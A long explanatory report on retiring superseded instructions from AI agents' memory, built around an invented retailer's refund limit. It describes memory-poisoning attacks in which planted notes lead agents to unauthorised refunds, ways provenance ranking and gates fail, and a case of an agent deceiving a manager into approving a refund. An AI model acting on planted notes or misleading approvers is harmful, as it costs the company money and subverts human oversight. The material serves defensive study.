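Xu and colleagues also found that an attack can fail at first but leave a dangerous note behind. In one set of tests, only 8% of attacks led to an unauthorised action, but the agent rewrote 99% of the planted claims as something more authoritative, such as the user's own history. A company that counts only harmful actions would miss those notes.

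### Ranking notes and gating actions

TMA-NM and the firewall are both gates that control whether an agent may act on a note. Other systems use provenance to rank notes, which determines which ones the model reads. Karunanidhi tested this defence in their own memory product and found that ranking can fail in either direction.

The product gives each note a score. Leaving out terms that don't affect the comparison, the formula is:

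*score = (w_s × similarity to the question) + (w_t × trust)*

Internal notes have a trust value of 0.7 and untrusted notes have 0. An untrusted note ranks above an internal one if its similarity is higher by more than *0.7 × w_t / w_s*, where *w_t* and *w_s* are the weights on trust and similarity. At the product's default weights (*w_s* = 0.60, *w_t* = 0.15), that threshold is 0.175. The false memories exceeded the genuine evidence in similarity by 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it.

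Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust (*w_s* = 0.45, *w_t* = 0.35), so an untrusted note needed a lead of 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%. But in another test with no false memories, where the genuine evidence came through an untrusted channel, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. The system did not retrieve the evidence for any of the 120 questions.

The retailer could not solve this by adjusting the numbers, as an invented case with the same weights shows. Suppose the agent searches for the refund limit and finds the $500 note, with a similarity of 0.85, and a note of the real policy, with a similarity of 0.53. In another task, it searches for a customer's new postal address and finds the customer's email containing it, with a similarity of 0.85, and an irrelevant internal note, with a similarity of 0.55.

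| Search | Default weights | Higher weight on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | $500 note 0.510, policy note 0.423 | $500 note 0.383, policy note 0.484 |
| New address | Email 0.510, irrelevant note 0.435 | Email 0.383, irrelevant note 0.493 |

The default weights return the right address but the wrong limit, and the higher weight on trust returns the right limit but the wrong address. No setting gets both right. The threshold would have to be above 0.32 to reject the false limit and below 0.30 to keep the true address. In a large store, so many irrelevant internal notes could outrank the email that it never enters the context.

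Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved notes that may come from untrusted sources, but has not tested this. In *MemPoison*, ranking records by source did little to stop attacks, except those that needed several records to appear together.

A gate avoids the conflict because it does not have to hide the email. The agent can read the new address and ask the customer to confirm it before sending anything there. The $500 note can stay in view too, as long as the agent cannot use it to justify a refund. But a gate does not help the agent find the right policy, so the retailer should also load the policy directly whenever a refund is under discussion.

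### What a gate costs

A gate delays legitimate work whenever a true fact comes from outside. Motwani measured this effect with six current models in a simulated back office. Over 60 sessions, the agent received details such as suppliers' bank accounts, some from the user and some from documents. For each model, Motwani planted 150 false items or instructions. The table shows how many caused a wrong action under three conditions: no labels, labels the model could see, and labels the software also enforced.

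| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was almost enough to stop four of the models from acting on untrusted notes, but GPT-6.1 Terra and Llama often acted on notes visibly labelled untrusted. A company that relied on labels would therefore have to test its agent again after every change of model. In all 990 cases where both a trusted and an untrusted note were in view and the model used one of them, it used the trusted one. The failures came when there was no trusted note, which is another reason to load the refund policy every time.

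The remaining 5% for Llama came from confirmation requests that the simulated user wrongly approved. This user approved one bad request in ten. When Motwani raised that rate to half, Llama's figure rose to 15%. The models that did not use untrusted notes never sent the user a bad request, so this change did not affect them.

Motwani tested enforcement with no attacker present. It reduced the share of requests that agents completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. The result was the same across models because 15 of the 105 requests were the first to depend on a particular outside fact, and each of those required one exchange with the user. The software then stored the answer as the user's own statement, so the user didn't have to give it again. The number of added exchanges therefore depends on how many outside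 facts an agent needs, not on how many requests it handles.

Labels without enforcement hindered the cautious models more. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without asking the user, because the software merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and labeled the result untrusted. Gemini then asked again for information the user had already given, which accounted for 80 of its 155 exchanges with the user. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate prevented these repeated questions.

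These figures come from simple attacks that did not adapt to the defence, and from a simulated user who always knew the right answer. Real staff may have to look things up, and they may approve requests carelessly if they see too many. The refund limit should be easy to protect, since the finance office can supply it directly. Most questions to staff would be about facts that customers provide, such as new bank details.

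### Wrong labels and compromised sources

A gate depends on correct labels, and labeling text by its channel can misidentify who wrote it. With the "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, the company writes the hidden text, but it reaches the assistant in a prompt that the user appears to have sent. A monitor that trusts everything in the user's channel would record that text as the user's own wish.

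Xu and colleagues measured how much such errors affect the firewall. When they forged 10% of the confirmation records, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they labelled 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. Missing labels were safer, because the firewall treats an unlabelled item as untrusted. With 20% of the provenance labels missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through.

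Compromised sources are a harder problem. TMA-NM requires two trusted sources so that an attacker who controls one of them cannot approve a planted value. In Louck's tests on three models, attacks failed when one source was compromised and succeeded 67% of the time when two independent sources were. When the two compromised sources were in the same administrative domain, attacks also succeeded 67% of the time if the monitor only counted sources, but always failed if it detected the connection. The retailer should likewise treat the policy document and a project file generated from it as one source.

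The requirement for two sources is also limited because it applies only if an untrusted memory supports the value. If an attacker takes over the finance office's account and changes the policy to $500, the monitor labels the new figure as trusted, finds no untrusted memory in step 2, and allows the payment in step 3. Requiring two people to approve every policy change would protect against this better than any check on the agent's memory.

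### False statements that lead to no protected action

A gate examines payments and other protected actions, but a false note can do harm without triggering a protected action. The agent might wrongly tell a customer that refunds up to $500 are automatic, or give an employee the wrong figure for a training document. Planted recommendations also avoid the gate, since the assistant only gives advice and the user makes the purchase. Louck found that planted memories continued to bias answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which is not designed to prevent such bias. Showing the source beside an answer helps only if the reader checks the source.

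A biased answer can also lead to a genuine approval. Suppose the agent asks a manager to approve a $450 refund and adds that it is "within the $500 limit". If the manager believes this and approves the refund, the gate will accept the approval because it came from a person with the right authority. Xu and colleagues state that their firewall cannot prevent approvals obtained by deception. The retailer could reduce this risk by having its software show the current policy on the approval screen, along with the source of any other limit the agent mentions.

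Blocking a payment also leaves the false note in memory, so the agent may keep quoting the $500 limit to customers until someone removes the note.

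## How records practice withdraws superseded copies

A gate can stop an agent from acting on an outdated text, but the text remains until someone removes it. Records offices plan for removal in a retention schedule, which specifies how long to keep each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards.

### A retention schedule as a procedure

Staff who apply a schedule to a record go through six steps:

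1. Find the record's class. Texas uses the term "records series" for a group of records with the same function and the same retention period.
2. Identify the office responsible for the official copy.
3. Identify the event that starts the clock, such as the replacement of a policy or the closing of a complaint.
4. Count the retention period from that event.
5. Check for a legal hold, which suspends destruction while a lawsuit, an audit or a similar matter is open.
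6. Destroy the record or transfer it to an archive, and log the disposal.

The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Retention Schedules for Texas State Agencies and Public Universities* (2024) gives agency rules, policies and procedures the code "AC+3". AC stands for "after closed", which for this class means the date the agency replaces or ends the policy. The agency then keeps the old text for three more years. A policy that has been in force for twenty years has no destruction date, because the three-year period hasn't started.

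Similar bodies choose different retention periods. Texas agencies keep directives on general office procedure for one year after replacing them, while South Plains College's *Records Management Schedule* sets five years for local government policies. The state periods are legal minimums, although the Commission also recommends them as maximums.

A state agency needs special permission to destroy a record whose class is missing from its approved schedule, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Certified State Agency Records Retention Schedules*. A company that adopted this rule would have to add a class for its agents' memory notes before deleting any.

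Organisations can keep evidence of a disposal after the record is gone. Texas agencies keep the authorisation to destroy a record for three years and the log of disposals for ten. They don't have to log the disposal of routine messages and other material of temporary use. ISO (2024) gives general guidance on who should be responsible for disposal and how to assess the process.

### The schedule entry for the refund rule

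Suppose version 4 of the invented retailer's refund policy, which sets the $100 limit, took effect on 1 March 2026. The retailer adopts Texas's three-year period and writes separate entries for the old policy and its working copies.

| Step | Version 3 of the policy, official copy | Working copies of version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Company policies | Duplicates for daily use, such as the $200 line in the project file |
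| Office responsible | Finance | The team that maintains each file |
| Event that starts the clock | Version 4 takes effect | Version 4 takes effect |
| Period | Three years | None: remove from use the same day |
| Legal hold | Finance suspends destruction | The team saves a dated copy outside the agent's reach, then corrects the live file |
| Disposal | Destroy and log | Replace the line with a link to the current policy |

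Finance would normally destroy version 3 on 1 March 2029. If a customer sued in January 2029 over an old refund and the case ended in September, finance would keep version 3 until September.

The retailer's other texts need different treatment. The customer's email about a $500 limit was never a copy of the policy, so it could follow a rule similar to the one for complaints at Texas agencies, which keep them for two years after closing them. The agent's memory note is a derived copy, so the retailer can't assume that the entry for duplicates covers it. Drafts of the policy are another category, and Sam Houston State University has used a separate class for the working files staff produce while writing policies.

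### When a convenience copy becomes the official record

The Texas State Library and Archives Commission warns that if an office destroys its official copy and a convenience copy survives, the convenience copy takes on official status. The office must then produce it on a valid request, and can't destroy it while a hold applies. The University of Texas at Austin's *Convenience Copies* (2012) calls the surviving copy an "unmanaged master record". All the legal obligations for a master record apply to it, but probably no one is looking after it.

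*Official Record Responsibility*, a manual from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), says a convenience copy can also become a record if someone significantly annotates or signs it. An employee who wrote "finance says this still applies" beside the old refund limit might therefore create a new record. Both institutions advise staff to treat a copy as official if they can't tell which kind it is.

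Offices should therefore destroy convenience copies no later than the official copy. Suppose the retailer followed the Texas rules and destroyed version 3 on schedule, but a branch had left a duplicate in a shared folder. In a lawsuit a year later, the retailer might have to search for and hand over a document it believed it no longer had.

Official status in this sense concerns record-keeping and doesn't put the $200 limit back in force. The risk is that an agent searching the shared folder will find the duplicate and follow it.

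The Texas deadline is also much too late for an agent's working copies. An office can comply by destroying its duplicates on the same day as the official copy, three years after the rule changed. If the retailer followed that deadline, its project file could still give the agent the wrong limit for three years.

### Withdrawal from use and destruction

Withdrawing a text stops people and agents from relying on it, while destroying it also removes the evidence of what it said. The retailer has several options for the $200 rule, and each has different effects on the agent and on an auditor who later examines the payments.

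| What the retailer does | Can the agent load the rule? | Can an auditor read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it in the project file | Yes | Yes |
| Moves it to an archive closed to the agent | No | Yes |
| Destroys every copy | No | No |
| Destroys the official copy but misses the project file | Yes | Only by finding the leftover |

The last option is the worst, because the agent still has the old rule while the best evidence of its status has gone.

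A legal hold forbids destruction, but it doesn't require the retailer to keep applying an old rule. Staff who are ordered to preserve everything about refunds may be afraid to change the project file. They should save an unaltered copy, record the date, and then correct the version that the agent loads.

Version control makes it easier to withdraw a superseded instruction, since it keeps the earlier text when somebody edits a file. An agent with permission to run Git commands could still open that text, but the old instruction would no longer enter its context at the start of every session.

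### Obsolete documents in ISO 9001 and ISO 13485

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a worker makes a part from last year's drawing. The 1987 edition of ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, required that "obsolete documents are promptly removed from all points of issue or use", as quoted in Archives & Museum Informatics' *Literary Warrant for Functional Requirement #10a*.

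The 2008 edition was less strict about keeping old documents. According to a summary by The 9000 Store, a supplier of quality manuals, organisations had to prevent unintended use of these documents and label any they kept. The 2015 clause on document control, which the Aviation Suppliers Association reproduces, doesn't explicitly mention obsolete documents, but it requires protection from "improper use", control of changes, and arrangements for retention and disposal. Working from a superseded procedure would still be improper use on any sensible reading, so the duty remains in a more general form.

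ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. According to NSF, a certification body, the main principles remain in place. LRQA's *ISO 9001:2026*, a guide to the draft, describes a new, auditable requirement to plan and control changes to the quality system.

ISO 13485, the standard for medical devices, has kept the more explicit approach. ISO (2016) based it on the 2008 edition of ISO 9001, which the 2015 edition had already replaced. I3CGlobal's *ISO 13485 Document Control* explains that a manufacturer should mark obsolete documents, remove them from active use and keep at least one copy for a period determined by the device's lifetime and the applicable regulations. Teaching notes in the University of Technology's *Document Controls of Medical Device* (2025) add that the manufacturer collects and destroys the other copies.

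A former US rule, reproduced by FindLaw, required device makers to remove obsolete documents from all points of use or otherwise prevent their unintended use. Since 2 February 2026, US regulations have incorporated ISO 13485 instead, according to MedDeviceGuide.

Medical device makers keep the old copy because a device may fail years after manufacture, and investigators will need the instructions that applied when it was made. By the same reasoning, the retailer should keep version 3 for as long as anyone can dispute a refund the agent paid under it, even if that is longer than three years.

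An agent's points of use are all the places from which software can put text into its context. An "obsolete" stamp may be enough for a factory worker, but it is less reliable for a model that reads the stamped text along with the current version. In Hu and Ramachandran's tests on small models, removing the outdated item worked better than giving every item a source and a date. The retailer should therefore stamp the archived policy for human readers and keep it out of the agent's searches.

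### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of an instruction that it had stopped using nine years earlier. The instruction was a piece of software called Power Peg. It ran inside a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the events:

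1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where other software could still activate it.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how many shares of a parent order it had already traded. Power Peg needed this count to know when to stop. Knight didn't retest it.
3. From 27 July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
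4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
5. Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a count to stop it.
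6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. These then started running Power Peg as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, and its loss came from these positions. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

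The SEC found that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have caught the missed server. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing count. Knight also had few automatic limits on what the program could do. The account that collected the unexplained positions had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the system that sent orders.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

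Code or an instruction can fall out of use without being withdrawn. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but it could still run. Similarly, a $200 limit in a subfolder's instruction file may have no effect for months and then apply when the agent opens another file in that folder.

A reused phrase can also cause much the same problem as Knight's reused flag. Suppose the retailer's old project file defines the "standard limit" as $200, and its new procedures use the same phrase for $100. If a manager tells the agent to apply the standard limit, the agent could apply the old $200 limit. Giving the new limit a different name, or stating the dollar amount in the instruction, would avoid this.

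When an agent misbehaves after a change to its instruction files, staff may naturally respond by restoring yesterday's files. If those files contain the superseded $200 limit, restoring them brings the limit back everywhere, including in places where someone had already corrected it. Staff should check which rules an old version contains before they restore it.

An old instruction can also become more dangerous when the conditions around it change. The $200 limit might have been safe while a manager reviewed all refunds at the end of each day. If the retailer has since dropped that review, a leftover copy could do more harm than the limit did when it was in force.

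The comparison is weaker in another respect, because Power Peg was defective by 2012, whereas the retailer's old rule still does what its writer intended. Testing the rule would therefore find nothing wrong, so somebody has to compare it with the current policy to see that it is out of date.

Knight also knew it had eight servers, so a second technician could have compared the code on each. A company can similarly list its instruction files, but paraphrases in memory notes, summaries and briefs are harder to find.

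Code is also more predictable than a model. Every order with the flag set activated Power Peg on Knight's eighth server. A model given both limits may follow the right one in a test and the wrong one a week later, so one successful test is weak evidence that an old copy is harmless. But a model can detect the conflict and check with a manager, which Knight's server could not do.

The harm would usually be smaller too, so it could go unnoticed for longer. Knight's error was obvious within an hour, but a refund agent that occasionally pays an extra $150 might do so for months, particularly if the payments look like ordinary refunds.

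### Erasing an instruction and proving what it was

Deleting every record of the $200 rule would stop the agent from following it, but would also make past payments hard to explain. Suppose the agent paid a customer $150 on 5 March without asking anyone. If it had received only the $100 limit, the model failed to follow a clear instruction. If the project file still gave the limit as $200, the model followed its instructions and the retailer's record-keeping was at fault. The retailer needs to know which happened, because retraining staff to update files won't help if the model doesn't follow the instructions in them.

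The official policy records what the company decided, so it can't show what the agent received. A dated version of the old project file can help show that, which makes it separate evidence even if its wording is identical to the policy's. The retailer should save that version before deleting the line from the live file.

Even the project file is incomplete evidence, because a session that started before the correction may have kept the old text in its context. A log of each payment can fill this gap by recording the amount, the time, and the rule the agent relied on, including its version and source file. Recording a version number is usually better than copying the whole policy into every entry, as long as the retailer keeps the text of each version at least as long as the logs. Otherwise, an entry could cite version 3 after the text of that version is gone.

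The retailer has good reasons not to keep everything. Conversations may contain customers' names, addresses and bank details, and EU data-protection law limits how long a company may hold personal data without a continuing need. A refund policy normally contains no personal data, so the retailer can keep old versions for years and delete the conversations much sooner. The payment log falls between the two, and can record an order number instead of the customer's details.

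The log also needs to be inaccessible to the agent, because an agent that can search it could learn the old rule from an entry such as "paid under the $200 limit."

### Log-keeping duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some companies to keep logs regardless of their own retention schedules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, which supply these systems, and deployers, which use them, to keep any logs they control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

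These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, sets new dates for the three sections that contain the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the regulation's publication date as 24 July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the changes were in force.

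| High-risk system | When the log-keeping duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and biometrics | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under listed EU safety laws | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

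The European Commission must handle machinery separately, by adding requirements that reflect the Act's log-keeping rules to the machinery regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

An ordinary refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the retailer may have no duty to keep logs under these articles. If the retailer used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it probably would have that duty from December 2027. Changing one figure in the agent's instructions seems unlikely to count as a significant change in design, but rewriting them so that the agent rejects applicants without human review might.

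A company with this duty should check its software's default settings. Claude Code, for example, deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a company that uses them as its logs has to make sure the period is long enough.

The logs may still not prove which instruction an agent followed. Article 12 requires logging events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but doesn't expressly require logging the full text of every instruction in the context. A log could show that an agent rejected an applicant at 10:42 without showing that it was using last year's criteria. A company that wants this proof has to log the version of each rule and keep superseded versions where investigators can read them but agents can't.

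## How to withdraw an instruction from agent memory

It is fairly easy to keep an old rule readable for investigators but not for agents when the rule sits in one file. It is harder once an agent has read the rule and written other things from it. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. They list "deletion propagation" among five properties such agents should preserve, meaning that withdrawing an item should also apply to whatever the agent made from it. They found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on giving it up.

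The invented retailer wants to retire the $200 limit, which means keeping one copy as evidence but letting no copy guide the agent. A customer who asks an agent to forget their bank details wants nobody to be able to recover them. Most experiments test requests like the customer's, so they set a stricter standard than the retailer needs.

### Where the $200 rule survives

Suppose a manager messaged the agent last year about the $200 refund limit, and the agent saved the note "refunds up to $200 are fine". By the time the finance office lowers the limit, copies of the rule may exist in seven places.

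| Place | What it holds | Why deleting the note doesn't clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Source message | The manager's words | The software stores conversations separately |
| Extracted memory | "Refunds up to $200 are fine" | This is the visible note, so deletion does remove it |
| Summary | "Small refunds go straight through" | The agent wrote it as a separate text |
| Search index | Numbers that represent the note's meaning | Some indexes only mark an entry as deleted |
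| Cached output | A saved answer that a $150 refund needs no approval | The software reuses the answer without reading the note |
| Learned procedure | "Check the order, then pay if it is under $200" | The procedure has its own copy of the figure |
| Backup | Everything above, as of last night | Deletion changes only the live system |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, read the code of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In one trial, they asked mem0 to delete everything about two messages that contained three secrets. No live memory mentioned the secrets afterwards, but all three were still in mem0's files.

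A history table like this is harmless to the retailer, and even useful as evidence, as long as the agent can't search it. But if the table still holds a customer's bank details that were supposed to be deleted, the deletion has failed.

Consumer assistants have similar gaps. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a fact from the "Saved memories" of Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to forget the fact, but Copilot mentioned it again because the fact was still in the chat history. In Google's Gemini, Ohrimenko deleted the prompts that mentioned Paris, but later replies still revealed where the user lived. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

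### Asking an agent to forget

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether memory systems obey requests to forget. Their benchmark, BEMULA, has 50 long conversations with 135 such requests. In five of the six types of request, the user asks the system to forget a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category, a period of time, or a conclusion the agent could draw. In the sixth, the user replaces a fact with a new value.

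A system that never stored a fact would appear to forget it perfectly. Xie and colleagues therefore made a control version of each conversation, in which small talk replaces the request to forget. A system is credited with forgetting a fact only if it can recall that fact in the control version. They also asked about unrelated facts, had the system learn a similar new fact, and tried to extract the old one with five kinds of trick question, such as role play.

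A request passes only if the system gets all of these questions right. The best result was two of 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems passed none. The table shows the separate scores for five memory systems running on GPT-5.6-Luna.

| System | Recalled the fact in the control version | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted trick questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
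| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |
| A-MEM | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |

Often the request never led to a deletion. SimpleMem, for instance, turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request can't change them. LangMem did delete things, but it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to delete.

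Replacing the $200 limit with $100 is most like the sixth type of request. On the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value was still in memory, and no system was credited with resisting more than 30.5% of the trick questions about it. Some of the uncredited questions may be tricks that would not have worked in the control version either. The conversations were synthetic, and the agents had no tools that could leave further copies in caches or logs.

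The retailer can use the control version in its own tests. Before withdrawing the rule, it should ask a copy of the agent to process a $150 refund and check that the agent pays without approval. If the retailer repeats the request after the withdrawal and the agent asks a manager, the withdrawal probably caused the change. Asking only "what is the limit?" would be a weaker test because, as in *STALE*, an agent can answer correctly and still act on the old rule.

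### Recovering a rule from what is left

Even if every statement of a fact is gone, other records may imply it. In *MEMCUT*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into fifteen long scenarios. Each secret has about eight ordinary messages that reveal it only in combination. In one example, a company hired a firm owned by its finance chief's wife. One record names the firm, another names its owner, and others identify the owner's spouse and the spouse's job.

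The researchers measured recovery in two ways. For native recovery, the model answered a question about the secret using whatever its memory system retrieved. For residual recovery, the researchers gave the same model every surviving item derived from the secret or its evidence. If residual recovery is much higher than native recovery, the system appears to have deleted the secret but still stores information that reveals it.

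Deleting the message that stated the secret, along with everything derived from it, left the secret more recoverable than native recovery suggested. In a system that retrieves individual messages, native recovery fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, but residual recovery stayed between 85% and 99% across all five systems tested.

The researchers then had a model pick ten more messages to delete from the twenty that a search returned. Breaking every route to a secret took three deletions on average and never more than five, so ten should have been enough. Residual recovery was still between 39% and 76%, mainly because the search had found only about half of the evidence. Deleting all twenty results instead of ten lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 points. Widening the search to sixty results while keeping the ten deletions lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points.

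Zhang and colleagues designed the evidence themselves, so these figures don't show how often real records reveal a deleted fact. Refund records plausibly would reveal one. Suppose the retailer's log shows that the agent paid $150 and $195 without asking but sent a $205 refund to a manager. The log doesn't include the $200 limit, but an agent that learns procedures from past cases could infer the limit and start applying it again. Deleting the log would destroy evidence the retailer may have to keep. It would be better to label each case with the version of the policy that applied and let the agent learn only from cases under the current version.

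### Making every copy unreadable

When the aim is erasure, software can destroy the key to encrypted data and leave the data where it is. Giving each memory its own key isn't enough, because a summary of a deleted message would have a separate key that still works. Ameur and colleagues solve this in a system called LinEra by making each key depend on others:

*key of a memory = hash of (the keys of all its parents + a secret value of its own)*

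A hash is a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. A memory's parents are all the texts the model could see when it wrote the memory, whether or not it seems to have used them. To forget a message, LinEra changes its master secret so that nobody can calculate that message's key again. The keys of every summary, fact and index entry descended from the message also become impossible to calculate. The software doesn't have to find those items, and the copies in backups become unreadable without anyone changing them.

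In the largest test, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memories. They then asked the system to forget the secrets and took the role of an attacker with every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets exposed, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| LinEra, with only the three most similar texts as parents | 13 |
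| LinEra, with everything the model saw as parents | 0 |

The 13 leaks were partial and revealed the subject of a secret. They happened because guesses about which texts had influenced a memory were sometimes wrong.

The method also erases memories that had nothing to do with the secret. If a memory has *f* source messages behind it, and users forget a random share *p* of all messages, its chance of surviving is about

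*(1 − p)^f*

If a memory depends on four messages and 1% of messages are forgotten, the memory has about a 96% chance of surviving. But the agent usually wrote summaries from whole sessions and earlier summaries, so the average memory depended on 181.5 messages. Forgetting 1% of messages then erased 73.0% of memories, and the agent's score for answering questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Writing new summaries from the surviving messages restored the score to 27.9 and took 19 minutes for 169 sessions. When the model wrote from four messages at a time instead, forgetting 1% of messages erased only 3.8% of memories.

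LinEra would suit erasing a customer's bank details, but it is a poor way to retire a refund rule that the retailer needs as evidence, unless a copy is archived outside the agent's memory. It also can't erase information from the model's weights, from other messages that repeat it, or from copies that left the system earlier. The security proof assumes that an attacker never gets an older version of the master secret, so the nightly backup must not include that secret.

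### Repairing what was built on the old rule

Erasing everything that depends on the $200 rule would also discard useful work, such as the steps for checking an order. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a procedure that keeps what it can. Applied to the refund rule, it works as follows:

1. **Record the event.** Version 4 of the policy corrects version 3.
2. **Find the descendants.** The software follows recorded links from version 3 to every item the agent made with its help. It ignores items that are merely similar.
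3. **Block them all.** The agent can't use any of these items while repairs are under way.
4. **Choose a treatment for each.** The software can rerun the calculation behind a cached answer, rewrite a summary or procedure from sources that are still valid, or retrain a learned skill. It removes anything it can't rebuild.
5. **Decide which repairs are worth making.** This depends on their value, their cost and what they depend on.
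6. **Repair in order.** If a procedure draws on a summary, the summary comes first.
7. **Test and release.** An item returns to use only if it passes its tests and the repaired items it depends on are ready. Failed repairs, and anything that needs them, stay blocked.

For step 5, let *w* be the value of repairing an item, *c* the cost, and *λ* the weight the operator puts on cost. The software picks the set of repairs with the highest total of

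*w − λc*

and may include an item only if it also includes everything that item needs. Zhao and colleagues prove that a standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly. The values below are invented, with *λ* at 0.3, the setting they used.

| Item | Value | Cost | *w − λc* | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory note | 1.0 | 1 | 0.7 | Nothing |
| Weekly summary | 0.2 | 2 | −0.4 | Nothing |
| Refund procedure | 3.0 | 2 | 2.4 | The summary |

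The software repairs all three items. The summary alone isn't worth repairing, but the procedure depends on it, and the two together are worth 2.0.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents using tools (ToolBench) and of long tasks that rely on memory (MemoryArena). Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use after a change. MemoRepair left none, because it blocks them all first. The share of repair candidates that it returned to service is more informative. The table shows that share and the resources MemoRepair used compared with attempting every possible repair.

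| Change to the source | ToolBench: released | ToolBench: cost | MemoryArena: released | MemoryArena: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 22.4% | 61% | 5.1% | 62% |
| Correction | 45.1% | 57% | 33.1% | 76% |
| Change of tool or interface | 36.5% | 66% | 17.0% | 64% |

Attempting every repair would have released only slightly more candidates. After corrections on ToolBench, for example, the share released would have been 48.8% instead of 45.1%. A new refund limit is a correction, the easiest case because version 4 supplies the replacement figure. Even after corrections, more than half of the candidates stayed blocked, so the retailer should expect its agent to lose some abilities for a while.

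MemoRepair depends on complete links. When the researchers removed 1% of them at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A single missing link can stop the software from reaching a whole branch. Weak tests are another risk. The full set of tests caught every stale item, but checking only that a repaired item had the right format let 88.6% of stale items through, and checking only that it still did its task let 29.8% through.

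An agent may also have learned the old procedure through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Repairing the memory store then barely changes the learned behaviour. In a test on a fine-tuned model, repairing the store alone suppressed 12.5% of what the model was supposed to forget, compared with 86.4% when the researchers also retrained the model.

### Making old copies fail

MemoRepair has to find a copy in order to block it. Three other controls let software reject an old copy whenever it turns up.

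After an instruction's expiry date, the agent must renew its copy before relying on it again. This works even if the agent never learns that the instruction has changed, but the agent can still use an outdated copy until that date. The date limits only how long the agent may use its copy, not how long the company's rule applies.

A deletion marker, which database engineers call a tombstone, is a short entry such as "refund limit, version 3: withdrawn 1 March" that stays in the store after the rule's text is deleted. If somebody restores an old backup, the software compares it with the markers and removes version 3 again. The markers therefore have to be stored separately from the backup and outlast any backup or disconnected device that could bring the rule back.

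With a version check, software compares its copy of an instruction with a current source before acting on it. The refund agent would have to send the policy version with each payment request, and the payment system would refuse any request based on version 3. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes the same check for agents that hand work to one another. Each handover raises a number, and the system they want to change accepts only requests with the latest number. An agent that wasn't told about the handover may keep working, and only the check at the target stops it. Jarmak adds that a request with the latest number must still go through the normal checks, since a refund request that cites version 4 could be wrong in other ways.

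For a payment, the version check protects the retailer most because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory. But it needs a connection to the current source, which must be trustworthy.

### How The Update Framework detects old versions

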